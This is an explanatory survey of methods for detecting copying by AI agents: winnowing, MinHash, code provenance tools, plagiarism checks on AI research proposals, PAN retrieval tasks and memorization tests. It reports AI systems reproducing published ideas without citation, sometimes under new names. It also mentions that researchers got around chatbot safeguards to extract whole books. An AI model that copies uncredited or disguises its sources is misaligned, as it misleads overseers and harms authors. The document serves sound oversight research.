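The fingerprints are 23, 12 and 29. If an agent then writes "A lamp went dark", its text shares the eight characters "lampwent" with the first phrase. These characters make up four pieces with the hashes 45, 12, 70 and 38. The hashes fill a window in both texts, so winnowing keeps 12 in both and finds the match.

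Winnowing always detects a shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters, which is 8 here. It may detect a run of 5 to 7 characters, and it ignores anything shorter than k. If the hashes behave like random numbers, it keeps a fraction 2/(w + 1) of them. Schleimer and colleagues tried k = 50 and w = 100 on 500,000 web pages. The index kept just under 2% of the hashes and could still find any shared run of at least 149 characters.

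Simpler ways to select hashes don't give this guarantee. Keeping every 50th hash fails if someone adds a character at the start, because all the later pieces shift by one. Keeping the hashes that are divisible by 50 avoids that problem but can leave long gaps. On the same web pages, one stretch of almost 30,000 characters had no fingerprint, so a search would have missed anything copied from it.

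For program code, the clean-up step can also replace every variable name with the letter V. A copied function then has the same fingerprints even if someone has renamed all its variables. But this also makes independently written functions look more alike, and it removes details that could reveal copying, such as a misspelled name.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

Winnowing can find a shared passage in two otherwise different documents. *Near-duplicate search* looks for documents that share most of their wording or code, and a common method for it is MinHash. It estimates the *Jaccard similarity* of two sets of pieces, A and B, which is the number of pieces they share divided by the number that occur in either:

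J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two lamp phrases have ten and nine pieces and share four. That makes 15 different pieces in total, so J is 4/15, or about 0.27.

MinHash estimates J without comparing the full sets. It hashes every piece and keeps only the smallest hash from each document. Each of the 15 pieces is equally likely to have the smallest hash overall, and the two documents' smallest hashes match only if that piece is one of the four shared ones. The probability of a match is therefore 4/15, which is J. MinHash repeats this with, say, 200 different hash functions and uses the proportion of matches as its estimate. For the lamp phrases, the standard error would be about 0.03.

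A search also has to avoid comparing the output with every document in turn. One way is to divide the 200 hashes into 40 groups of five and look only at documents that match the output on all five hashes in at least one group. The probability that a document passes this test is

1 − (1 − J^5)^40

This is almost 1 if J is 0.8, about 72% if J is 0.5, and about 5% for the lamp phrases.

MinHash works well for detecting a whole story copied with a few altered sentences, but poorly for a short passage copied from a long book. If an output consists of 200 words copied from a 100,000-word novel, J is only about 0.002, and the test above would almost never pick out the novel. Schleimer and colleagues credit Andrei Broder with distinguishing *resemblance*, which is how similar two documents are as wholes, from *containment*, which is how much of one document occurs in the other. An overseer looking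 for borrowed passages needs to measure containment, which winnowing can do.

### Renamed and rewritten code

Programmers often adapt code when they copy it, and language models can do the same. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard classification that divides similar code, or *code clones*, into four types.

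| Clone type | What differs | Exact search | Winnowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only spacing, comments or layout | Finds stretches with the same layout | Finds it after clean-up |
| 2 | Names, types or fixed values | Finds only the text between the changes | Usually finds it |
| 3 | Some statements, which the copyist added, removed or changed | Finds unchanged stretches | Finds unchanged stretches that are long enough |
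| 4 | All or most of the code, which still does the same job | Misses it | Misses it |

A type 4 clone may well be independent creation.

Renaming defeats exact search because each new name breaks the match. Suppose the original contains "if total > limit: total = limit" and an agent changes "total" to "amount". The longest stretches that still match are "> limit:" and "= limit", which occur in many unrelated programs. The search still returns the original, but nothing distinguishes it from the other results. Winnowing works better because it counts how many fingerprints two programs share, and the copy still shares more with the original than with an unrelated program.

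However, winnowing gets slower in proportion to the size of the corpus, which is a problem with billions of files. Gurioli and colleagues therefore built HybridSourceTracker, which narrows the candidates first. It uses a neural network with 300 million parameters to turn each piece of code into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar code. They trained the network to place a 60-token fragment near the complete snippet it came from, and renamed some of the variables in half of the fragments.

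To search for a source, HybridSourceTracker computes the embedding of the suspect code and retrieves the 100 snippets with the closest embeddings. An index that links neighbouring embeddings lets it do this without checking every snippet. It then compares the fingerprints of those 100 snippets with those of the suspect code, using k = 5 and w = 4, and ranks the snippets by Jaccard similarity.

They worked with 10 million snippets from The Stack v2, a public collection of code, and set aside a tenth for testing. In the largest test, they searched 100,000 snippets for the sources of fragments 7 to 480 tokens long. In half of the fragments, they gave each frequently repeated word a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string. A search scored 1 if it ranked the true source first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, or 0 if it missed the source. The table gives the average scores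 as percentages.

| Tokens in fragment | Exact search (OLMoTrace method) | Winnowing | Embeddings alone | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 46.0 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

HybridSourceTracker was about as good as winnowing on 30-token fragments and 5.4 percentage points better on 60-token fragments. That was its largest lead, because winnowing also does very well on longer fragments. HybridSourceTracker did much worse than winnowing at 7 and 15 tokens, where the embedding search often left the true source out of the 100 candidates. An overseer checking short fragments against a small collection would do better with winnowing alone.

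Exact search did best at 7 tokens, since fragments that short rarely contain a changed name. A fragment of 60 tokens contains about 16 names on average, so renaming is much more likely to prevent an exact match. The comparison with exact search may be somewhat unfair, though, because Gurioli and colleagues describe the fragments in that test as renamed, while only half of the fragments in the other tests were.

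The experiment's task is also easier than checking an agent's work. A simple program did the renaming, no language model wrote any of the test fragments, and the true source was always in the collection. In practice an agent may have written something new, and an embedding search will still return the 100 nearest snippets. The overseer would need to ignore results below some similarity score, and the experiment doesn't show how many programs that weren't copied would score above it. The experiment also didn't test types 3 and 4, which Gurioli and colleagues left out because such code may draw on many sources and have no single original.

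### What GitHub Copilot checks

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, searches for matches to its suggestions. According to GitHub, it compares a suggestion and the surrounding code (about 150 characters) with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. Depending on the settings, Copilot discards a matching suggestion or shows it with a reference. The reference links to the files that contain the code and includes the licence, if Copilot found one. GitHub says some Copilot products can't block matches and show references instead.

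The first version of Copilot's filter only blocked suggestions. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as a filter for matches of at least 150 characters, ignoring whitespace, and announces the references as an alternative for developers who want to see where similar code came from. This filter catches a function that Copilot reproduces exactly, but can miss the same function with new variable names.

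When a programmer accepts a suggestion in the editor, Copilot logs any match. It doesn't check suggestions the programmer has altered or code the programmer wrote. Copilot's cloud agent, which works on tasks by itself, records references to matching code in the session log. Someone who reviews only the finished code could therefore miss a reference that Copilot provided.

GitHub says that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions typically match public code. That figure leaves out shorter and edited copies, as well as code from private repositories and other websites, so Copilot may copy more often than that. GitHub also refreshes the index only every few months, so the filter may miss recently published code, such as a function that an agent copies from a new repository.

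A match in the index shows that the code is public, but not whether the model trained on that particular file. Copilot may even have written the code first, for another user who then published it. Comparing dates can help rule that out.

References are useful only if they lead to relevant code. Gurioli and colleagues report that Bifolco and colleagues studied the links Gemini and Bing Copilot attached to generated code and found that up to 48% of Gemini's links were unrelated to the code.

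### What a match leaves open

A match between an output and a training document shows that the model probably had access to the text, but not that the document caused the output. Liu and colleagues warn against reading OLMoTrace's results as causal. In one of their examples, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool matched the phrase to fan fiction about hobbits. But the line is also well known from a film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction may have borrowed it too.

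Short matches also turn up in text that the model couldn't have copied. Barmina and colleagues checked sentences that did not occur whole in the training corpora and still found matching stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, the longest being 49 tokens. They therefore counted only matches of at least 50 tokens as long, though they hadn't calibrated that threshold on text from outside the corpora. GitHub (2021) faced a similar problem in an early study of Copilot, which began with 453,780 Python suggestions and automatically filtered out many of them before anyone looked for copying.

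Longer matches are less likely to be accidental, but many of them are boilerplate. When Barmina and colleagues let models write without a prompt, most of the long matches they inspected were licences, code, templates and other standard text. For OLMo 3, coding exercises and other code made up 72 of the 100 outputs they examined. An overseer who gets a list of such matches for every piece of work may soon stop reading it.

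One remedy is to ignore text that occurs in many documents. HybridSourceTracker, for example, ignores any fingerprint that appears in more than 0.5% of the files. But a stricter limit can hide the source. When Gurioli and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.1%, the average score fell from 71.8% to 32.5%. An early version of OLMoTrace dropped every match that occurred more than ten times. Its developers later removed the rule because many documents have more than ten copies in the corpus. The rule would also have hidden a famous poem, the kind of text a model is likely to have memorized.

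Repeated text also makes it harder to say where a passage came from. In OLMo 3's training corpus, the first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred between 18 and 71 times, depending on the type of prompt. The model may have learned the passage from any or all of these documents. A long match with any earlier document is enough to show an editor that the passage isn't new, but to credit the author, the editor has to find out who wrote it first.

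None of these tools will find an idea that an agent has restated in entirely new words. Barmina and colleagues mention SoftMatcha 2, a search tool that allows for added, missing or substituted words, but a thorough paraphrase may keep too little of the original wording for it to work either.

### When nobody else can search the corpus

OLMoTrace and SimpleTrace work on OLMo because its developers publish the training data. Most developers don't publish theirs, even when they let anyone download the finished model. They could still run OLMoTrace on their own data and show users the results, but an outside overseer would have to trust them to search everything and report what they find.

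Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission adopted a template for this summary in July 2025, in which companies list the kinds of data, the main public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text. They don't have to include the documents themselves, so, as Gurioli and colleagues point out, nobody can search the summary for a passage.

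The summaries can still help establish access. If an overseer suspects that a story was copied from a certain fiction website, finding that site in the summary makes it more likely that the original was in the training corpus. The overseer still needs a copy of the original to compare. If the site isn't listed, the model may have learned the story from a smaller site that the company didn't have to name, or from a dataset that included a copy.

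Gurioli and colleagues would like developers to publish their training data, or at least a searchable index of it. An index would let an overseer look up a suspicious passage without downloading the whole corpus, but it could also reveal private or copyrighted text. If it gave the number of times any phrase occurs, someone could reconstruct a document from a few known words by repeatedly trying continuations and keeping those that occur. A developer could make this harder by accepting only long passages and limiting the number of searches.

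Public web data is a partial substitute. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three recent crawls of the web. Their index is a compressed suffix array, which stores one position in 32 and works out the others when needed. Compression reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text but slows searches. Counting a 1,000-character string took between 8 and 25 seconds on two of the collections. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public archive of about a petabyte of web text, would take 1,200 days on one machine or 19 hours on 1,500 machines.

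A long match in an archive of the open web can give an overseer a source to compare with the work, even if the developer discloses nothing. If there is no match, the agent may still have copied from a source that was never on the open web, such as a scanned book or a licensed newspaper archive.

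## Finding copied ideas in new wording

To detect an idea that an agent has copied and reworded, the overseer has to find the source among everything published earlier and then judge whether the work takes its idea from that source. The search may miss the source, or it may return the source and the overseer may dismiss it as another paper on the same subject.

Most of the evidence comes from research proposals and papers. A proposal is mainly an idea, and it can be compared with the published literature, which is large and records when each work appeared.

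### Experts who looked for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI systems. Thirty-six were new proposals. The other 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to showcase their systems: ten papers by The AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments and writes them up, and four proposals from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024).

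Gupta and Pruthi produced the new proposals with the code that Si and colleagues had released. For each of 12 topics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, read related papers, generated 500 ideas, dropped the near-duplicates and expanded the rest into proposals, which then competed in a tournament. Finally, as a plagiarism check, the model searched for similar papers and discarded any proposal it judged substantially the same as one of them. This check removed only about 1% of the proposals, and every proposal the experts saw from this pipeline had passed it.

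The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the suspected source papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on the replies, but couldn't reach every author.

| Score | Meaning | Source authors confirmed | Including unconfirmed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point by point | 7 (14%) | 9 (18%) |
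| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 5 (10%) | 9 (18%) |
| 4 or 5 | | 12 (24%) | 18 (36%) |

Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, including two of the four from Si and colleagues. The other seven were among the 36 new proposals, about 19% of that group.

One of the two proposals from Si and colleagues describes a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is about an answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun had published a method for this in 2023. In their method, the model answers the same question several times, and a weighted adjacency matrix (a table with a number for each pair of answers) records how similar the answers are. The proposal uses the same structure but calls it a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi matched every part of the proposed method to a part of the 2023 paper, and Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed with them.

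In a similar case, a paper by The AI Scientist combines two diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. It closely follows an earlier paper by Park and colleagues. Both papers use the same mechanism to weigh the two models, and the newer paper's "diversity loss" does almost the same job as the earlier paper's "diffusion prior loss". The AI Scientist searched for related work over 20 rounds but did not cite the earlier paper.

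Gupta and Pruthi say the new names may be a sign that the model has learned to disguise existing work. But a model that has to produce a novel idea will probably give it a new name anyway, so the renaming is weak evidence of concealment. The 20 rounds of searching also suggest that an agent may leave out a source because it can't find it.

### Why earlier reviewers found the proposals novel

Si and colleagues had earlier found a result more favourable to AI. They recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers to write their own ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible than the human ones but more novel, and the difference in novelty was statistically significant.

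The two groups of experts had different instructions. The reviewers for Si and colleagues scored a shuffled set of proposals on qualities such as novelty, excitement and feasibility, and had no particular reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi's experts knew that an AI system had written every document. Their instructions included the hypothesis that such proposals contain a lot of plagiarism, and gave the right attitude as "Let me find the original paper to prove this point". They also received search tips and two worked examples.

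The results are compatible, because a proposal can be rated highly novel and still be copied from an existing paper. Reviewers judge novelty mostly by comparing the proposal with papers they remember, so an idea from a paper they haven't read can seem new, especially under a new name. Someone looking for plagiarism only has to find that one paper. The reviewers in the earlier study did not notice the source of the "resonance graph".

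Si and colleagues acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed that researchers test the ideas by carrying them out. The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), found large gaps between how AI ideas looked as proposals and how they fared in practice. Testing ideas this way helps in judging their quality but doesn't help much in judging their originality, since a copied idea that worked in the original paper may well work again.

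### How much the 24% shows

The instructions encouraged high scores, which Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge may have introduced confirmation bias. Source authors, whose replies are a partial check on this bias, upheld 12 of the 18 scores they reviewed and lowered the other six to 3 or 2. If the authors who couldn't be reached had upheld the same share of their six cases, the total would be about 16 of 50, or 32%. But source authors aren't neutral, and some may be quick to see their own work in someone else's. The experts also had limited time and may have missed sources, which is why Gupta and Pruthi consider their figure a lower bound.

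A more serious weakness is that the experts had no human-written proposals to check in the same way. If suspicious experts would also give a 4 or 5 to a fifth of human proposals, then 24% is about normal for the field. If they would do so for one in fifty, the AI system has a problem of its own. The score of 4 makes this comparison especially important, because a lot of ordinary research combines methods from two or three papers. (Human authors usually cite those papers, which the AI documents did not.)

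The scores measure resemblance, so some matches may be independent creation. *Reconstruction* (2026) suggests how often that could happen. Models received only a paper's reference list and tried to arrive at the paper's idea. The best single model succeeded for 13% of 643 papers, and a pipeline in which several models proposed and reviewed ideas succeeded for 36%. The pipeline still reached 31% on the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

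A bibliography is a strong hint about a paper's idea, because the authors chose those works with the idea in mind. A model that starts from a broad topic should arrive at the same idea much less often. Still, the experiment suggests that a matching idea is far weaker evidence of copying than a matching run of 30 tokens.

Gupta and Pruthi's instructions to their experts offer a way to measure coincidental matches. The experts could count a match only if the paper was published by April 2024, when Claude's training data ended, and had to note any later match in a comments box. Claude couldn't have learned the later papers in training. If the pipeline's search step couldn't return them either, the number of close matches among them would show how often the pipeline reaches a published idea independently.

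### Newer systems

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and nobody seems to have repeated the expert search with 2026 systems. The nearest follow-up is *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026). Six experts rated five proposals from different workflows, including ones based on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two workflows averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty.

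Saraogi and colleagues take these ratings as evidence that multi-step workflows can reduce plagiarism, although they ran no similarity checks and did not repeat the plagiarism search. The ratings can't support that conclusion, because Si and colleagues had also obtained high novelty ratings, and Gupta and Pruthi then found sources for two of the four examples that Si and colleagues had published.

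*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2026) compared scientific ideas generated by 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families. Another model searched the web for related papers and graded each idea's novelty against them. The grades didn't change significantly for any family. Novelty grades don't measure plagiarism, and the grader agreed only moderately with human experts, but the results give no sign that newer models copy ideas less.

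An idea can depend heavily on a few papers in the prompt. In the same experiment, the models received eight papers for each idea, and Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the text of the idea changed. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers had the largest effect on all four parts (the motivation, core idea, approach and plan for testing it). This is partly due to the order of the papers. Even after shuffling, the paper shown first accounted for 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence, while an equal share would be 12.5%. An overseer who has the prompt could use this method to decide which papers to read first, though a paper can influence an idea without being copied.

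### Retrieval and judgement as separate tests

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors on proposals they knew to be copied. They chose 480 papers, 40 for each topic, and told GPT-4o to turn each one into a proposal that kept the method but changed the terminology, framing and stated motivation. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do this.) Each model then tried to detect the plagiarism with the source paper supplied, with a search of the research-paper database Semantic Scholar, and from memory alone.

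| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o's higher score from memory is probably due to its having written the disguised proposals itself.

If a model judges a source equally well whether it finds the paper or is given it, GPT-4o's search must have found the source for about 77% of the proposals (68.5/89.0), and Claude's for about 58%. GPT-4o would detect 89% of the copies with a perfect search, but only 77% with perfect judgement and the same search. Retrieval is therefore the bottleneck in this test, as Gupta and Pruthi conclude.

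Gupta and Pruthi gave 36 of the disguised proposals to two other tools: Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by keyword and by embedding. Neither identified any of the sources. A detector that catches up to about 8% of such cases could still plausibly miss all 36, but it would be little use to an overseer. On the AI documents with confirmed plagiarism, OpenScholar listed the true source once and Turnitin never did.

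The 89% score doesn't show that a detector can reliably judge plagiarism, because the test set apparently contained only plagiarized proposals. A detector that always answered "plagiarized" would have scored 100% when it had the source. A useful test also needs honest work on the same subject.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from PAN, a series of competitions in which teams test text-analysis software on shared data. The organisers supplied pairs of similar papers. In most pairs, the second paper contained paragraphs from the first that a language model had reworded. About three in ten pairs contained no copying. In most of these, a model had reworded some of the second paper's own paragraphs, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising AI wording.

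The best method compared embeddings of paragraphs and flagged any pair above a similarity threshold. It found about 83% of the copied material, but only about 45% of what it flagged was copied. One likely reason is that paragraphs on the same narrow subject have similar embeddings even if they were written independently. A 2012 method that looked for overlapping words found only about 5% of the copied material. On PAN's older data, the ranking reversed and word overlap did best, so a detector tuned to thorough paraphrase may do worse on lightly edited copying.

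Judging how new an idea is against all the related work seems harder still. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and used the peer reviews to grade each idea's novelty from 1 to 5. Models received each idea with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average. None of the seven models identified any of the 15 ideas in the test set with the lowest grade, "not novel". The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

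The best model, GPT-5, was off by 0.93 grades on average, which is worse than the 0.86 average error from answering 3 every time. Peer reviewers' grades are subjective, so even a good judge would sometimes disagree with them. But the models' written justifications contained most of the reviewers' arguments about what was already known. An overseer may therefore learn more from a model's list of overlaps with earlier work than from its grade.

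The chance of a false accusation also grows with the number of candidates a search returns. Suppose it returns ten papers and the judge wrongly reports copying in 5% of comparisons with an unrelated source. If the errors are independent, an honest proposal has a 40% chance of at least one false accusation (1 − 0.95^10). At an error rate of 1%, the chance is still about 10%.

### Keyword search after a paraphrase

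In 2026, PAN's plagiarism detection task returned to retrieval, which means finding the sources of a copied text. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) explains that the exact boundaries of a copied paragraph matter less when a model can paraphrase heavily. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had language models write 200 papers, each merging two to four published ones. A model first merged two abstracts and shortened the result, then used it and the two source papers to write a full paper. If there were more sources, the model repeated these steps with the new paper and the next source. The competing systems had to find the sources among 100,000 articles.

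The organisers' main baseline was BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. BM25 gives a document points for each word it shares with the query, with more points for rarer words. It limits how much repetition counts and adjusts for the document's length. The weight for rarity is roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 100,000 articles, a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, while a technical term that occurs in 20 has a weight of about 8.5, roughly 12 times as much.

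The table gives recall@10 and recall@100, the average share of a paper's sources that a system placed among its first 10 or 100 results.

| Method | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best team (JLP) | 0.854 | 0.963 |
| BM25 | 0.577 | 0.782 |
| Embeddings of documents | 0.445 | 0.726 |
| Matching numbers | 0.170 | 0.220 |

BM25 did better than the embedding model that had performed best in 2025. The organisers think this is because technical terms often stay the same in a paraphrase. A model can reorder a sentence and replace its verbs, but the name of a particle or an algorithm may have no synonym. Most of the papers were about physics or computer science, which have many such terms, and each was long enough to contain several.

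An agent that also renames the technical terms would be harder to catch this way. Gupta and Pruthi told GPT-4o to change the terminology and keywords, while the PAN prompts called for paraphrase and synthesis but included no instruction to avoid the sources' terms. This may be one reason search did so much better at PAN than OpenScholar did on the disguised proposals. The PAN systems also had full papers to work from, and the sources were always in the collection.

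Numbers also tend to stay the same when an idea is reworded. Many papers share the same numbers, so they rarely identify a source by themselves, but they can be very useful once the overseer has a candidate source. One of GPT-4o's disguised proposals renamed all three parts of a published training method but kept the claim that it could extend a model's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in one day on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Claude found the original paper, noticed the identical figures and concluded that the proposal was a reformulation.

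The JLP team's system used each sentence of the suspect paper as a separate query, running a BM25 search over whole articles and an embedding search over paragraphs. It gave each article points based on its position in each list of results, then ranked articles by their total. The team tested queries ranging from one sentence to the whole document on 200 practice papers it had built, and single sentences worked best. A whole merged paper mixes the vocabulary of up to four sources, whereas a single sentence is more likely to come from only one.

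This also helped JLP find more than one source per paper. When a paper had three sources, many other systems found only the one the model had added last, which had the most influence on the text.

These results probably overstate how well the systems would do on ordinary AI-written papers. The organisers removed shorter papers, then had two language models score the rest, partly on how many searchable traces of their sources they contained. Papers that were too vague to trace lost points. A third model chose the final 200 papers. JLP's recall of 0.854 therefore applies to papers selected partly because their sources could be traced.

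Search is much less reliable when the searcher has only a rough description of the idea. *Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) compared its own search system with the Deep Research tools of ChatGPT and Gemini. Given moderately detailed descriptions of ten papers, the three systems placed the right paper in their top five results in 11 of 30 total attempts. Given vaguer descriptions of the same papers, they did so in 6 of 30. The samples are too small to rank the systems, and the operator had ChatGPT's memory switched on during earlier testing. But even in late 2026, a search can easily miss a known paper when the query leaves out its distinctive details.

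### Papers with too little left to trace

The PAN organisers also made a less controlled set. They gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, three articles in a single prompt and asked for a new paper that drew on all of them. They kept all 543 usable results without selecting for traces of the sources. (After publication they found invalid queries in this set, and their corrected paper gives new results for it.)

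The best system that the organisers ran on this set had a recall@10 of 0.797. Most systems found a larger share of the sources than they had in the selected set, but they were less likely to rank a true source first. More papers also received low scores from every system. The organisers doubt that all of these papers still contain enough of their sources to count as plagiarism, so they did not use the set for the main competition.

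A low score can mean that the search failed or that there was little copying to find. In the selected set, one paper that no system could trace was about digital tools for mental health. The model had been given two source articles, one about turning stories into videos and the other about a type of neural network for images, and had apparently ignored both. The organisers could work this out because they knew what was in the prompt. Someone with only the finished paper could not have told it from a thoroughly disguised copy.

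## Testing whether a model has seen or stored a particular work

An overseer who suspects a particular source can test the model as well as the finished piece. For example, they can give the model the first half of a paragraph from the source and check whether it writes the second half. Tests like this try to answer one of three questions:

- Was the work in the training corpus? Estimating this from the model's behaviour is *membership inference*.
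- Can someone get the model to reproduce the work? Doing so is *extraction*.
- Does the model reproduce the work when nobody is trying to make it do so?

Whether a model trained on a work, whether it can reproduce the work, and whether it copies the work unprompted are separate questions. A model may have trained on a novel but be unable to reproduce a sentence of it. It may also reproduce a chapter when given the opening lines, but never when asked for a new story. Christiano's example is about unprompted copying, since his overseer asks for original work.

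### Extraction from a prefix

The usual extraction test uses a 100-token passage from a work. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, called the *prefix*, and has it continue by choosing the most probable token at every step (*greedy decoding*). The extraction succeeds if the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the rest of the passage.

This test misses a lot of memorized text, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, explain. One reason is that models in ordinary use choose tokens partly at random, so they can often produce a passage that greedy decoding never reaches. *Probabilistic extraction* therefore calculates how likely the model is to produce the passage. For a prefix x and a passage with tokens y₁ to y₅₀, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

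p = P(y₁ given x) × P(y₂ given x, y₁) × … × P(y₅₀ given x, y₁, …, y₄₉)

The model can compute the probabilities of all 50 tokens in one pass over the text, so the tester doesn't have to generate anything. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if p, the product of these probabilities, is at least 0.001. This is a high threshold because it requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

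The usual test also misses copies with tiny differences, such as an extra space next to a dash. *Near-verbatim extraction* adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model has a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 71.6% chance of producing either the exact text or a near copy. The usual test misses this passage because greedy decoding gives a slightly different version.

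There are too many possible near copies to check each one, since replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage allows more than a trillion versions. Random sampling is also impractical because a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.001 threshold takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead use a form of *beam search*, which extends partial continuations with likely next tokens and keeps only the 20 most probable at each step. A memorized passage has a highly probable token at almost every step, so the passage and its close variants are usually kept. Their combined probability is a lower bound on the true total, and finding it takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

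The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 in Llama 2 7B to 535 in the 13B version and 4,324 in the 70B version. Exact matching missed roughly a third of these passages in both the 7B model (76) and the 70B model (1,606). For 1,289 of the 1,606, the model could not have produced the exact text, because at some point the next token was not among the 40 candidates it could choose from. Someone who tested only for exact text would have concluded that the model couldn't reproduce these passages.

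### When reproduction shows memorization

A model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen, because the passage is predictable or the prompt gives too much away. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a method that searches for a short prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and earlier researchers had taken that success as evidence of memorization. But it also worked for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

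They therefore compare each passage with *controls*, which are similar passages that the model can't have memorized. The tester scores the suspected passage and N controls in exactly the same way, for example by the probability of the text after its prefix. The p-value is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the suspected passage, the p-value is 0.001. A passage outside the training data would rank this high only once in 1,000 tests, if the controls are comparable.

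Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and, as controls, 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training cutoff. When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. It also completed 1.84% of the controls (the false-positive rate), so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of its successes on the training passages. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the controls.

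The 10-token result also shows how misleading an average can be. If every token were as hard to predict as in the earlier estimate of chance matches (3 bits), the model would match a 10-token ending by luck about once in a billion attempts. It matched about once in 54, because some Wikipedia passages are very formulaic and the model was given the 50 tokens before the ending.

One test compared whole books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. The threshold for each was the highest-scoring passage in the newer book, after quotations from older texts were removed. The newer *Hunger Games* novel, for example, quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model has almost certainly seen. By this standard, the model had memorized almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, but 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci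 Code*.

The model would almost never output most of this text. The probability thresholds were as low as 10^−27, which is high only compared with the probabilities for text the model had never seen. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* consisted of passages that someone could expect to get word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison with controls and someone could get the model to output it in a realistic number of attempts.

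Failing the test doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized a passage, since a different prompt might bring it out.

### Whole books from commercial models

These methods need the probability of each token, which the companies behind commercial chatbots often don't reveal. But a tester can still ask a chatbot for text and compare the output with the original. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, continued the text only after the researchers got around their safeguards.

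They measured the results by *near-verbatim recall*:

near-verbatim recall = words of the book in long matching blocks / total words in the book

To find the blocks, they first look for identical runs of words that occur in the same order in both texts. They join runs separated by no more than two words and discard anything shorter than 20 words. They then join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and keep only those with at least 100 matching words, not counting the words in the gaps. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

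| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

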